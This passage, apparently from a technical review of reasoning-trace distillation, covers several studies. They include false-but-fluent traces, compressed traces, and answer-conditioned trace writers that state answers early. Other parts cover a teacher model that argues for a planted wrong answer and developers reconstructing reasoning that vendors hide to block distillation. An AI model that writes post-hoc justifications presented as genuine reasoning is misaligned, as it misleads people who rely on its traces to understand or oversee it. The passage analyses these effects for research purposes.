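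These results apply to questions that need a fact more than a calculation. A small model can choose "bodybuilder" in one step, but it probably can't solve a long algebra problem that way, so putting the answer first should hurt its performance more on such problems. The comparison between positions is also imperfect, because the example rationale that the researchers print begins "The answer is B". A student that wrote its rationale first may often have committed to an answer in its opening words.

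### False steps with correct answers

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested fluent traces whose steps are false. Such traces are closer to a bad fabrication than shuffled text, which is obviously broken. Each trace followed a template with two steps that a program can check. The first classifies the question, and the second quotes the fact needed to answer it.

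One question lists Morus Hasratyan's jobs and asks who else employed him while he worked for Haigazian University, in 1965 and 1966. The correct trace gives the relation between the two jobs as "during" and quotes the line about the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975. A false trace gives another relation and quotes a line about an irrelevant job, but the training text still ends with the correct answer, the museum.

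The researchers used three datasets. CoTemp QA has questions like this one about overlapping dates, MARCO has real search queries with long passages, and bAbI has short tests of simple deduction. The table gives the accuracy of the final answers in percent.

| Dataset | Student | No traces | Correct traces | False traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen, 1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama, 1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
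| CoTemp QA | Llama, 8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Qwen, 1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama, 1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen, 1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama, 1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Students trained on correct traces scored higher than those trained on false ones in four of seven comparisons. They scored lower in the other three, but on bAbI the difference was only three questions out of 376. The eleven-point loss on CoTemp QA is much too large to be due to chance in the choice of test questions, although another training run might give a different gap. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the small students learned the structure of the traces and ignored their meaning.

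In five of the seven rows, however, students trained without traces did better than those trained on correct traces, and in some of these rows they did best of all. A student that can find the answer directly in the passage has little need for a trace, so it matters little whether the trace is true. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about problems that the student can't solve without writing out steps.

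Traces clearly helped a lot in only one case, the Qwen student on MARCO. Correct traces added 22.9 points, and false ones added 16.9, about three quarters as much. Someone who saw only the gain from false traces might conclude that those traces were sound. However, without traces, Qwen scored only 3.4% on MARCO while the Llama student scored 33.4%, so Qwen may have had trouble producing answers in the expected form, and any clear template might have fixed that.

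It is also unclear how thoroughly the false traces misled the students. On CoTemp QA, students trained to quote wrong facts still quoted the right one 57% (Qwen) and 74% (Llama) of the time. On MARCO, they quoted the right fact more often than students trained on correct facts did, 53% against 41% for Qwen and 44% against 21% for Llama. This is hard to explain unless the scoring gives credit for partial matches. As expected, training on false traces made accuracy on the classification step much lower on every dataset.

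Bhambri and colleagues also tested whether correct traces and correct answers go together in the outputs of students trained on false traces. The chi-squared statistic was 0.34 for Qwen and 2.93 for Llama, both below the 5% significance threshold of 3.84, and they conclude that trace correctness and answer correctness are independent. But a result below the threshold means only that the data are compatible with independence. If the two were independent, a statistic at least as large as Llama's would still occur about 9% of the time.

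A related experiment points to the same conclusion in models with no earlier training. Bhambri and colleagues describe work by Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), who trained transformers to solve mazes, using the steps of a search algorithm as traces. Accuracy held up when they swapped the training traces, and this remained true after reinforcement learning.

The traces that taught most students best were also the hardest for people to follow. In a second experiment on CoTemp QA, Bhambri and colleagues trained students on R1's traces, on GPT-4o-mini's summaries of those traces, on its explanations of them, and on the correct template traces. R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for every student except an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the template traces gave the lowest. The researchers then asked 100 people, 25 for each type of text, how well the reasoning helped them understand the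 model's conclusion. On a five-point scale, R1's traces scored 3.3, the explanations 4.3, the summaries 4.5 and the template traces 4.9.

Readers cannot see how a model reached its answer, so their ratings of a trace measure how convincing and clear the text is. A trace writer that aims for clear, well-organised reasoning may please a human reviewer but produce weaker training text.

### Shortened traces

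If students need only some of a trace, a developer could cut the rest. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) collected about 283,000 traces from each of two open teachers, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120B, keeping only those that ended in the right answer. The questions, most of them multiple choice, came from mathematics, science, medicine and everyday reasoning. Two other models rewrote every trace more briefly, with instructions to preserve the essential steps, key insights and answer. The results were between 9% and 21% of the original length.

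The raw traces gave the highest overall accuracy in all 14 combinations of teacher, student and training method. The table shows only the results for the Qwen teacher and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. "Milder" and "harder" refer to the amount of compression.

| Student | Raw | Milder compression | Harder compression | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
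| Qwen, 9B | 86.2 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 78.1 |
| Llama, 8B | 65.7 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen, 0.8B | 52.8 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 39.0 |

Griot and colleagues report that, across all their runs, students trained on compressed traces keep about 89% to 96% of the accuracy they would have with raw ones. But much of that accuracy doesn't depend on traces. The milder compression kept about 60% of the traces' gain over the answer-only score for the 9B Qwen student, 45% for Llama and 84% for the smallest student. The researchers suggest that the smallest student may have lost less because it couldn't imitate the long traces well.

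Students trained on the raw traces also saw more text, because every student went through its data once and the compressed sets contained only 12% to 30% as many tokens as the raw ones. Some of the gap may therefore come from the amount of training rather than from what compression removed.

To check whether compressed traces worked only because they were short, the researchers cut raw traces to the length of the more heavily compressed ones and kept the final answers. This removes most of each trace, including the end, where the teacher settles on its answer. The Llama student and the smallest Qwen student (under LoRA) learned substantially less from the truncated traces than from the compressed ones. For the two largest students, truncated traces were competitive with the heavier compression but didn't beat the milder one. Larger students can apparently learn from an incomplete solution,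 perhaps because they can already supply the missing steps.

Compressed traces beat raw traces in one area, mathematics. With the Qwen teacher, the Llama student scored 45.8% after LoRA training on raw traces and 58.1% after training on the milder compression. After training on raw traces, it wrote so much that it often hit the 8,192-token limit before answering. Answer-only training did even worse when the researchers updated all the weights. The smallest student scored 0.1%, but it too hit the limit on almost every question, so its score, like those from the shuffled rationales, is a poor measure of what it knew.

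Training loss, the other number a developer sees, is no better a guide. Truncated traces gave a lower loss than compressed ones in every run, because they were easier to predict, but students usually learned less from them. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) also found that data with a lower loss produced worse students.

Lù and Reddy trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to operate websites, using 2,322 recordings of tasks that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had completed successfully. Each step in a recording contained a page, written reasoning and an action. On WebArena, a test of 381 tasks on replicas of real types of websites, the student completed 31.0% of tasks before this training, 33.6% after training on the recordings without the reasoning, and 41.5% after training on the full recordings. Training without the reasoning thus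 added 2.6 points, and including the reasoning added another 7.9, or about 30 tasks.

This is stronger evidence than the multiple-choice results that reasoning text helps, because a single web task takes many decisions and the actions alone don't show the reasons for them. The agent that produced the recordings also didn't have the hints that a separate judge used to check success, so it wasn't writing its reasoning to fit a known answer. However, Google normally shows summaries of its models' reasoning, so the text may not be Gemini's raw trace. The experiment compares some reasoning with none, so it can't show whether this reasoning was accurate or whether a plausible account written afterwards would have helped as much.

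A comparison by OpenAI bears more directly on hidden traces. According to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, OpenAI trained students on coding and defensive security tasks, and those given exact traces outperformed those given high-level summaries. OpenAI compared the students after supervised fine-tuning and a small amount of reinforcement learning, so the advantage apparently lasted beyond the fine-tuning stage. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, treats protecting exact reasoning traces as a cybersecurity matter.

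O'Shei gives no figures for this comparison, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that traces are worth hiding. The direction of the result is plausible, since Zhang and colleagues and Griot and colleagues also found that raw traces taught more than shortened ones. But the comparison omits the condition that matters most here, which is training on fabricated traces. A developer without the exact traces can use these instead of summaries.

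Zhang and colleagues and Griot and colleagues reached different conclusions about how well the short text works as a substitute. In Zhang's experiments, training on summaries of R1's traces left the Qwen student below its untuned score on MATH500. Griot's compressed traces worked much better, even though most were shorter than those summaries. One likely reason is that the summaries imitated OpenAI's style, which describes a plan and leaves out the calculations, while the compressors had instructions to keep the essential steps. Another is that Zhang's student had already learned to write out solutions, a habit that training on terse text could damage, whereas Griot's Qwen students were base models and had less of that habit to damage.

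### What a student's accuracy can show

A gain in accuracy is evidence that a trace is true only if a false trace would have helped less. On CoTemp QA, the two small students did better with false traces than with correct ones, so a developer judging by their scores would have mistaken the false traces for the true ones. The 8B student did slightly better with correct traces. Larger students may be more sensitive to what a trace means, but the evidence for this is a gap of 2.7 points in one model on one dataset.

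The kind of damage matters as much as the size of the student. A student that reasons before it answers has to reproduce the style of its training traces every time, and it can reproduce fluent false sentences but not scrambled ones. That may be why shuffled rationales ruined the students in Wadhwa and colleagues' study, while false facts did much less harm in Bhambri and colleagues' study, although the two studies used different models and questions. Most fabricated traces are fluent, so the experiments with false facts are the better guide to them. If a trace writer includes a wrong step, as in the platoon problem, the student's score may not reveal it.

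The most important factor is probably whether the task requires the steps. Students could answer many of the commonsense and reading questions without a trace, and on those questions the truth of the trace made little consistent difference. Students are less able to do without a trace on physics problems and long coding tasks, so a trace full of errors should do more damage there. None of these studies tested that with controlled errors, so the eight-point gain on JEEBench could come from valid steps, longer outputs or the surrogate's style. A direct test would train a second student on the same traces with false intermediate steps, keeping the length and the answers the same. If the second student gained less, the content of the steps must have contributed to the original gain.

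Even that test would not reveal the teacher's real reasoning. A step can be valid even if the teacher never took it, and nothing in the training text distinguishes an invented valid step from a recovered one. Real reasoning can also teach badly. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a way of choosing a teacher's words as it reasons so that students learn less from them. On two sets of mathematics problems, students trained on these traces did significantly worse than students trained on ordinary ones, although the teacher's accuracy was the same. The teacher produced these traces before its answers, but a developer who judged them by the student's score would have rejected them.

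The obvious alternative is to check the steps themselves, but this is much easier when they follow a template than when they are ordinary reasoning. Bhambri and colleagues could score each step because they had reduced every question to a classification and a quotation. They acknowledge that no such general procedure exists for many mathematics and programming problems. Developers most often want reasoning traces for those subjects.

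## What students learn from a writer who already knows the answer

Developers can rarely check every step of a trace, so they usually keep the traces whose final answer is correct. A trace writer that can see the answer passes this check easily, but passing doesn't show whether its traces teach as well as traces written without the answer. The clearest evidence so far on that question comes from a controlled experiment from July 2026.

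### Two ways to get a correct trace

Let $q$ be a question, $a$ its correct answer and $c$ a trace. As before, a writer that sees only the question samples from $P(c \mid q)$, and one that also sees the answer samples from $P(c \mid q, a)$. If the developer throws away every trace from the first writer that ends in a different answer, the remaining ones follow

$$P_{\text{kept}}(c \mid q, a) = \frac{P(c \mid q)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{ans}(c)=a]}{P(\text{correct} \mid q)}$$

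where $\text{ans}(c)$ is the answer at the end of the trace, the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise, and the denominator is the model's success rate on the question. Filtering removes the failures but leaves the successes in their original proportions. If the model reaches the answer by substitution twice as often as by drawing a diagram, the kept traces will show the same ratio.

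A writer that sees the answer can readily write traces it would almost never write from the question alone. For the vector problem, such a trace might open with "The answer should be −1/3, so let me confirm that." A model that has seen only the question is unlikely to open that way and be right. The filter still accepts this trace, just as it accepts correct traces written without the answer, because it checks only whether $\text{ans}(c)$ equals $a$.

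Training pushes the student to give a high probability to every token in the trace. When the student reaches the words "should be", it has only the question to go on, unlike the writer, so it can only guess "−1/3". The student may therefore learn to guess first and explain later, which is a poor strategy for problems whose answers are hard to guess.

### One changed prompt

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured the harm from training on traces written by a model that already knew the answer. They had Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, write traces for a set of maths problems under two prompts, one that gave only the problem and one that also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They sampled two traces per problem under each prompt and kept the first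 correct one. They then dropped every problem for which either prompt had produced no correct trace, which left 935. Finally, they fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on the answer-blind traces and another on the answer-conditioned traces, with identical settings.

Qwen3-8B wrote the traces and was also the student, so neither copy could learn from a stronger model. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs.

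| Test | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Minerva (graduate-level science) | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (olympiad maths) | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |

The loss tends to grow with problem difficulty. On MATH-500, the two students did equally well on the easiest of the five levels, but the answer-conditioned student was about 20 points behind on the two hardest. AIME has only 60 problems, but the loss there was between 26.7 and 28.3 points in all three runs, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain it.

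Before this training, Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500. The answer-blind traces therefore produced no measurable improvement on the test, and the answer-conditioned ones made the model much worse. Using a student with such a high starting score is a good way to measure damage, but it can't show what a weaker student might gain from the same traces.

Length does not explain the loss. The answer-conditioned traces were about 5,800 characters shorter on average, so Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind trace to the length of its counterpart, keeping the correct answer. A student trained on these shortened traces scored 95.0%.

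The damaged student gave no answer on 7.4% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for the answer-blind student, and was 9.5 points less accurate on the problems both answered. Although it had trained on shorter traces than the other student, it wrote traces about 29% longer on the test. Lee and colleagues think it never learned how to find an unknown answer, so it kept writing without converging. The gap between the students was largest with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and persisted at 32,000.

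### Measuring how early the answer appears

Lee and colleagues looked for a visible sign of the problem in the traces and settled on how early each one states the correct answer. For a trace $c$, let $\text{pos}(c)$ be the point where the answer first appears, as a fraction of the trace's length. The answer-first rate of a collection $C$ is the share of its traces that state the answer within the first fifth:

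$$\text{AFR}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\mathbf{1}[\text{pos}(c) < 0.2]$$

Suppose four traces for the vector problem are each 10,000 characters long, and the answer, −1/3, first appears at characters 400, 1,500, 4,200 and 9,100. Dividing by the length gives positions of 0.04, 0.15, 0.42 and 0.91. Two of the four are below 0.2, so the answer-first rate is 50%.

In the training data, 47.4% of the answer-conditioned traces and 26.6% of the answer-blind ones stated the answer early. The model that wrote the answer-blind traces had no answer to copy. It may have guessed correctly early on, or the answer may have been a common number that came up for another reason. How often this happened depended on the problem. Where the answer-conditioned trace stated the answer early, the answer-blind trace for the same problem did so 48.9% of the time, compared with 6.0% for the remaining problems.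 A single trace that states the answer early is therefore weak evidence that its writer knew the answer, but a large difference in this rate between two sets of traces for the same problems is much better evidence.

### The instruction matters more than seeing the answer

The original prompt showed the model the answer and told it to write reasoning that reached that answer. Lee and colleagues separated the two by keeping the answer visible and changing the instruction.

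| Instruction to the trace writer | Student's MATH-500 accuracy | Loss against answer-blind |
|---|---|---|
| Write reasoning that reaches the answer | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Derive the solution from scratch and give the answer only at the end | 90.7 | 4.3 |
| "Final-check" (neutral) | 93.7 | 1.3 |
| "Out-of-band" (neutral) | 94.3 | 0.7 |

The two neutral instructions leave the answer in view without telling the model to justify it, and they remove almost all of the loss. The remaining loss may be a little higher than it appears in the table. The researchers trained these two students with a memory-saving setup, and an answer-blind student trained the same way scored 96.2% in its one run. Measured against that score, the losses would be about 2 points, which is still small compared with 16.2.

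This result complicates an earlier finding by Peng and colleagues that telling a model to hide the answer until the end made its trace depend on the answer more. A similar instruction here made the traces much better training material. The two studies used different prompts and models, but the comparison suggests that hidden dependence on the answer harms a student's accuracy less than open dependence does. Hidden dependence may still harm the student in ways that accuracy doesn't measure.

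### Removing one line

If early answers cause the harm, traces that state the answer early should produce worse students than the other traces in the same set. Lee and colleagues divided the 935 answer-conditioned traces into 438 that state the answer in the first fifth and 497 that don't, and trained a student on each group. The student trained on the first group scored 64.2% on MATH-500, and the other scored 86.2%. The two groups contain different problems, so the researchers also trained students on the answer-blind traces for the same problems. Those students scored 94.0% and 94.8%, which shows that the problems did not cause the lower scores.

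Subtracting the small gap between the answer-blind students from the large gap between the answer-conditioned ones gives

$$(86.2-64.2)-(94.8-94.0)=21.2$$

points for this run, and 16.9 on average over three runs. The late group still did 8.6 points worse than its answer-blind counterpart, so early answers account for most of the harm but not all of it.

The researchers then deleted only the line where the answer first appears in each of the 438 early traces. That line was typically about 300 characters long, or 1.4% of the trace. The student trained on the edited traces scored 88.8%, recovering 24.6 of the 29.8 points that separated the early group from its answer-blind counterpart.

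Deleting one line removed most of the loss while leaving almost everything else in the traces the same, so it is the strongest evidence in the paper about the cause. A rival explanation is that answer-conditioned traces may sound too confident, so that students stop questioning their own work. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) finds that a model trained on feedback from a copy of itself can lose the habit of expressing uncertainty as it reasons. But deleting the line helped without putting any doubts back into the traces, though a loss of expressed doubt might account for some of what remained. The experiment lacks a useful control, deleting a random early line of the same length, which would test whether any small cut near the start helps.

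### Other students, other subjects

Answer-conditioned traces also do damage when they come from a different model than the student. When a Llama-based reasoning model from Nvidia wrote the traces for a Qwen3-8B student, the answer-conditioned set lowered the student's MATH-500 score by 14.8 points. Traces from GLM-Z1-9B, which belongs to a third model family, reduced it by 10.2. A smaller student, Qwen3-1.7B, lost 6.9 points on average when it learned from Qwen3-8B's traces, but that average is not very informative because the losses in the three runs were 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0.

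In the programming version of the experiment, the answer was a reference solution, and the researchers kept only traces whose code passed the tests. They had 379 matched pairs. The answer-conditioned student scored 58.8% on MBPP+, and the answer-blind student scored 68.3%. The gap on HumanEval+ was 9.2 points, though only 1.6 standard errors from zero. 13.0% of the answer-conditioned traces contained a word-for-word fragment of the reference solution in the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 1.3% of the answer-blind traces.

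Multiple-choice tests showed no clear loss. On 2,000 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, the answer-conditioned student scored 54.0% and the answer-blind one 54.8%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the answer-conditioned student scored 40.2% and the answer-blind one 37.6%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the harm is confined to tasks where the model has to derive an answer. That fits the earlier finding that students can answer many multiple-choice questions without a trace. But these students had trained only on maths, so the result shows that a bad maths habit did not spread to multiple-choice questions, not that answer-conditioned traces about those questions would be harmless.

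Lee and colleagues also tested the method from *STaR* in which a model sees the answer only for problems it has failed. They trained one Qwen3-8B student on correct traces written without seeing the answer, and another on the same traces plus the "rescued" ones, written after seeing it. Rescued traces made up 45.8% of the larger set. Adding them lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 95.2% to 91.2%. A second model, which DeepSeek had made by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's outputs, lost 1.5 points. Rescued examples helped in the original STaR experiments, but the student there was a much weaker model.

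### Predicting the loss

The researchers repeated the main experiment with eight reasoning models, each learning from its own traces. The table shows how much the answer-first rate rose when each model could see the answer, and how accurate the resulting students were on MATH-500.

| Model | Rise in answer-first rate | Untrained | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
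| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 64.8 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 92.6 | 89.6 | 59.8 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 95.4 | 92.2 | 74.6 | 17.6 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 82.6 | 12.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 79.6 | 89.7 | 82.4 | 7.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 88.2 | 92.2 | 83.4 | 8.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 77.8 | 65.8 | 64.6 | 1.2 |

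The rise in the rate correlates with the loss at 0.96 (95% interval 0.79 to 0.99). For four of the models, Lee and colleagues recorded a prediction before they evaluated the students. Every prediction was too low, by 0.2 to 5.4 points. This suggests that a developer could screen a trace writer before training anything. But eight models is a small sample, and the researchers had to drop a ninth, Phi-4-reasoning, because both of its students scored below 5% and mostly rambled until they ran out of space. Phi-4-reasoning had by far the largest rise in answer-first rate, so nobody knows whether the pattern holds at that extreme.

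The last row shows that answer-blind training, the recommended alternative, made R1-Distill-Llama-8B 12 points worse than before training. The model's loss from answer-conditioning is small partly because training had already done so much damage. Writing traces without the answer avoids one problem, but it doesn't guarantee that training on them will help.

### Whether students inherit the habit

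A student might do worse even if it hasn't copied its training traces' habit of stating answers early. To check whether students copied the habit, Lee and colleagues measured the answer-first rate in traces the students wrote on MATH-500, where the students weren't shown the answers. Here the rate is based on the student's own final answer, right or wrong.

| Traces measured | Untrained model | Answer-blind student | Answer-conditioned student |
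|---|---|---|---|
| All traces with a usable answer | 38.7% | 36.5% | 48.7% |
| The 387 problems that all three solved | 37.1% | 35.8% | 45.2% |

The answer-conditioned student states its answer early more often, by 12.2 points overall and 9.4 points on the problems that all three solved. The overall gap was positive in each of three training runs. The untrained model already does this in more than a third of its traces, so training strengthened an existing tendency.

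Part of the gap also comes from trace length. The answer-conditioned student's traces averaged 17,882 characters, and the answer-blind student's averaged 13,884. In traces of these lengths, an answer stated at character 3,000 would appear 17% of the way through the longer one and 22% of the way through the shorter one, so only the longer trace would count as answer-first. When the researchers instead counted the traces that stated the answer within a fixed number of characters, the gap on commonly solved problems shrank to between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

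On the same kind of measure, the gap is much larger in the training traces. The answer appeared within the first 1,000 characters in 42.0% of the answer-conditioned traces and 12.2% of the answer-blind ones, a difference of about 30 points. If the students had fully inherited the habit, their own gap on commonly solved problems would be much larger than 2 to 4 points, so the evidence that they inherited it is real but modest.

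The habit of answering early may be stronger when the answer is wrong, which is when it does the most harm. Among 62 wrong answers from the answer-conditioned student, 74.2% appeared in the first fifth of the trace, compared with 44.7% of its correct answers. This would be expected if the student guesses early and then writes reasoning to support the guess. But wrong answers come mostly from hard problems, and any model might make more early guesses on those.

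The positional measure can't establish that the student has taken over a habit of post-hoc reasoning, which is how Lee and colleagues describe it. A model that states an answer early may then check it and change it if the check fails. Only a test of causal dependence can distinguish a real check from one that couldn't have changed the answer. The measure can also miss post-hoc reasoning, because a writer who had the answer from the start may mention it only in the last line, as some of the prompts described earlier ask. The answer-first rate doesn't measure disclosure either, since a student can state its answer late and still leave out what influenced it.

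### Students that mention a solution they never saw

On-policy self-distillation, a related training method, gives a more direct sign of inheritance. The student attempts a problem from the question alone, while a second copy of the same model, acting as the teacher, also sees a worked solution. The teacher assigns probabilities to each next token of the student's attempt instead of writing a trace, and training moves the student towards those probabilities. As with an answer-conditioned trace, the teacher has information that the student lacks.

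In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that students trained this way wrote phrases such as "the given solution" on test problems that came with no solution. An early answer could be a lucky guess, but this phrase is hard to explain unless the student picked it up from a teacher that could see the solution. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

The same experiment shows that a better solver can be a worse teacher. Given only the question, the model solved 76.4% of 725 competition problems in at least one of eight attempts. It solved 95.9% when given the full solution and 99.4% when given a plan of the solution. Students trained by the model with either of these aids scored 56% on AIME 2025, compared with a baseline of 66%. A third student, whose teacher saw the problem broken into smaller ones, scored 63%. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems,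 so these differences amount to a few problems each, though all three students scored below the baseline.

To see what the teachers were encouraging, Du and colleagues picked places where teacher and student disagreed strongly and let the teacher continue the text. This time the teacher's extra material was an outline of the solution's steps. Within 16 tokens, the continuations contained 507 explicit references to the outline and only 64 recognizable signs of correcting a mistake. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, describes this problem, which it calls leakage, as the student learning shortcuts that won't be available at test time.

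The teacher's useful advantage may not be access to the solution. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) reports that, in mathematics experiments with three sizes of Qwen3 model, teachers given only the problem often taught at least as well as teachers given the solution. The largest gains came when a teacher that reasoned at length supervised a student that answered without an explicit trace, whether or not the teacher had seen the solution.

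### When the answer is wrong

In the cases so far, the writer had a correct answer. A developer who copies a teacher whose reasoning is hidden has only the teacher's answer, which is sometimes wrong. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, misses about 15% of the questions in JEEBench. The writer might detect such an error if it worked through the problem, but not if it only justified the answer.

In *One Student, Many Teachers*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the correct answer in a teacher's prompt with a randomly chosen wrong one. The teacher, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, wrote full traces, and the researchers counted how many ended in the planted answer.

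| Subject | Questions | Followed the planted answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 44 | 59.1% | 13.3% |
| Biology | 40 | 62.5% | 14.0% |

The chance figure is the rate at which the model would pick the planted wrong option through ordinary mistakes. If it answers a share $s$ of questions correctly and spreads its errors evenly over the other options, the rate is $(1-s)/(k-1)$ for a question with $k$ options. A comparison teacher with no answer in its prompt chose the planted option at about this rate. In one case where the correct option was C, the teacher given A as the planted answer wrote that A was correct and that this ruled out the others.

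The effect is large despite the small samples, but the model is weak and had no training in following instructions. A stronger writer might reject the wrong answer more often or argue for it more persuasively. The questions were all multiple choice. Ma and colleagues leave mathematics to future work but expect the problem to be worst there, because a bare number gives the writer no intermediate steps to follow. The probe counts only final answers, so it can't distinguish a trace that argues for the planted option from one that just repeats it.

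A developer copying a hidden teacher cannot treat a trace's agreement with the teacher's answer as evidence that the answer is right. Zhang and colleagues, who developed Trace Inversion, suggest verifying the traces as a future improvement to their method.

### Why Trace Inversion's students improved anyway

Trace Inversion also shows its writer the answer, yet its students often improved. Some of the apparent conflict comes from the baseline. The table compares results from the two papers. The Trace Inversion results are for the Qwen2.5-7B student, with the weak surrogate and with R1 as the teacher. Their answer-blind column uses R1's raw traces, since R1 wrote them before it had an answer.

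| Student and test | Untrained | Answer-conditioned | Answer-blind | Change from untrained | Change from answer-blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 95.2 | 78.9 | 95.1 | −16.3 | −16.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 79.6 | 82.4 | 89.7 | +2.8 | −7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 71.2 | 71.8 | 72.2 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, JEEBench | 28.3 | 36.3 | 43.7 | +8.0 | −7.4 |

In three of the four rows, students trained on the same traces score higher than the untrained model but lower than students trained on answer-blind traces. Trace Inversion's headline comparisons make the gains look larger still, because their baseline is a student that training on answers or summaries had often made worse. The effect of the baseline is arithmetic and needs no further test, but it doesn't explain why Qwen3-8B fell so far below its starting point.

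The strength of the student before training probably explains much of that. Qwen3-8B was already a good reasoner, so training could more easily lower its scores than raise them. Even training on the solutions supplied with the multi-subject dataset lowered its MATH-500 score to 90.8%. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started lower and gained from answer-conditioned traces, although it would have gained more from answer-blind ones. Lee and colleagues' eight models are only a partial test of this explanation, because they also differ in family and size. R1-Distill-Llama-8B doesn't fit it well, since it started lowest of all and got worse with either kind of trace. A cleaner test would give the same traces to one model at several stages of its training.

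The two papers also used very different writers. Lee and colleagues told a model to reach a given answer, while Trace Inversion trained its writer on traces that a surrogate had produced without seeing the answer. If that training worked perfectly, the writer would sample from $P_{\text{kept}}(c \mid q, a)$, the distribution left after filtering the surrogate's answer-blind traces. It would then state the answer early only about as often as the surrogate does. In practice it will fall short by an unknown amount.

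This explanation has only indirect support. Lee and colleagues showed that the instruction to justify accounts for most of the loss, but they tested only prompted writers. Shen and colleagues trained a writer to prefer raw traces to prompted ones, and its traces produced a better student than prompted traces did. The writer could see the answer in both cases. Zhang and colleagues did not report the answer-first rate of their traces or train students on prompted ones. In Wang's rerun, the traces often restated the answer, and the student got stuck in loops, deriving the same result repeatedly. That resembles the failure to finish in Lee and colleagues' experiment. But Wang saw similar loops in a student trained on Qwen3.8-Max's real reasoning, so they are not a reliable sign that the writer had seen the answer.

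Seeing the answer can also help a writer with problems it usually fails to solve. Lee and colleagues kept only problems that the model could solve on its own, which was necessary for a fair comparison but removed the main reason to show it the answer. In *HEAL*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied the kind of problem this leaves out. Their teacher, Qwen3-32B, attempted 919 competition problems 30 times each. Where it usually failed, they showed it the answer and let it try again. On the hardest problems, they also cut its failed attempts off just before an early point where it had become much less certain, and let it continue from there with the answer in view. They then discarded the 20% of these traces that looked most like shortcuts, such as those that jump to the known result.

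About 39% of the final training set was answer-conditioned, slightly less than in Lee and colleagues' rescue experiment, but here the students improved. A Qwen2.5-14B student averaged 40.6% across five math and science tests before training. With the same number of teacher attempts, it averaged 51.1% after training on answer-blind traces alone and 58.9% with the full method. Without the shortcut filter, the average was about 54%, still higher than with answer-blind traces alone.

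Some of the gain comes from HEAL's training schedule, which introduces the harder traces in stages. When the researchers mixed all the data from the start, the average fell to about 55%. That still beat answer-blind traces, which suggests that a weaker student can benefit more from seeing hard problems solved than it is harmed by how the solutions were written. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects, because the hardest problems had few or no answer-blind traces to compare with.

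Ma and colleagues offer another example, although they argue against showing teachers the answer. Their biology questions came without real explanations, so they had a much larger Qwen model write some from each question and its verified answer. They trained a teacher on these explanations, but the teacher doesn't see the answer when it supervises the student. The student's accuracy on 50 biology questions rose from 32% to 62%. The fabricated explanations evidently didn't prevent this improvement, but the questions were multiple choice. There was also no comparison set of explanations written without seeing the answer, so we can't tell whether those would have worked better.

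One experiment could separate most of these explanations. A prompted writer and a Trace Inversion writer would each write traces for all 935 of Lee and colleagues' problems, given the answers. Researchers would then train a strong student and a weak student on each set, and on the existing answer-blind traces. If the Trace Inversion set did little harm to the strong student, the main cause would be how the writer learned to write. If both sets harmed the strong student and helped the weak one, the student's starting point would matter more.

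## Whether the student's written reasoning drives its answers

Lee and colleagues measured where students state their answers, which doesn't show whether the reasoning determines those answers. The writer of a fabricated trace already has the answer when it starts writing, so the trace can't affect that answer. The student starts with only the question and writes its trace before answering, so the whole trace is part of its input when it answers and can affect the answer it gives.

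The training loss even encourages this. For one example, it splits into two parts:

$$-\log p_S([\hat{t};y]\mid x) = -\log p_S(\hat{t}\mid x)\;-\;\log p_S(y\mid x,\hat{t})$$

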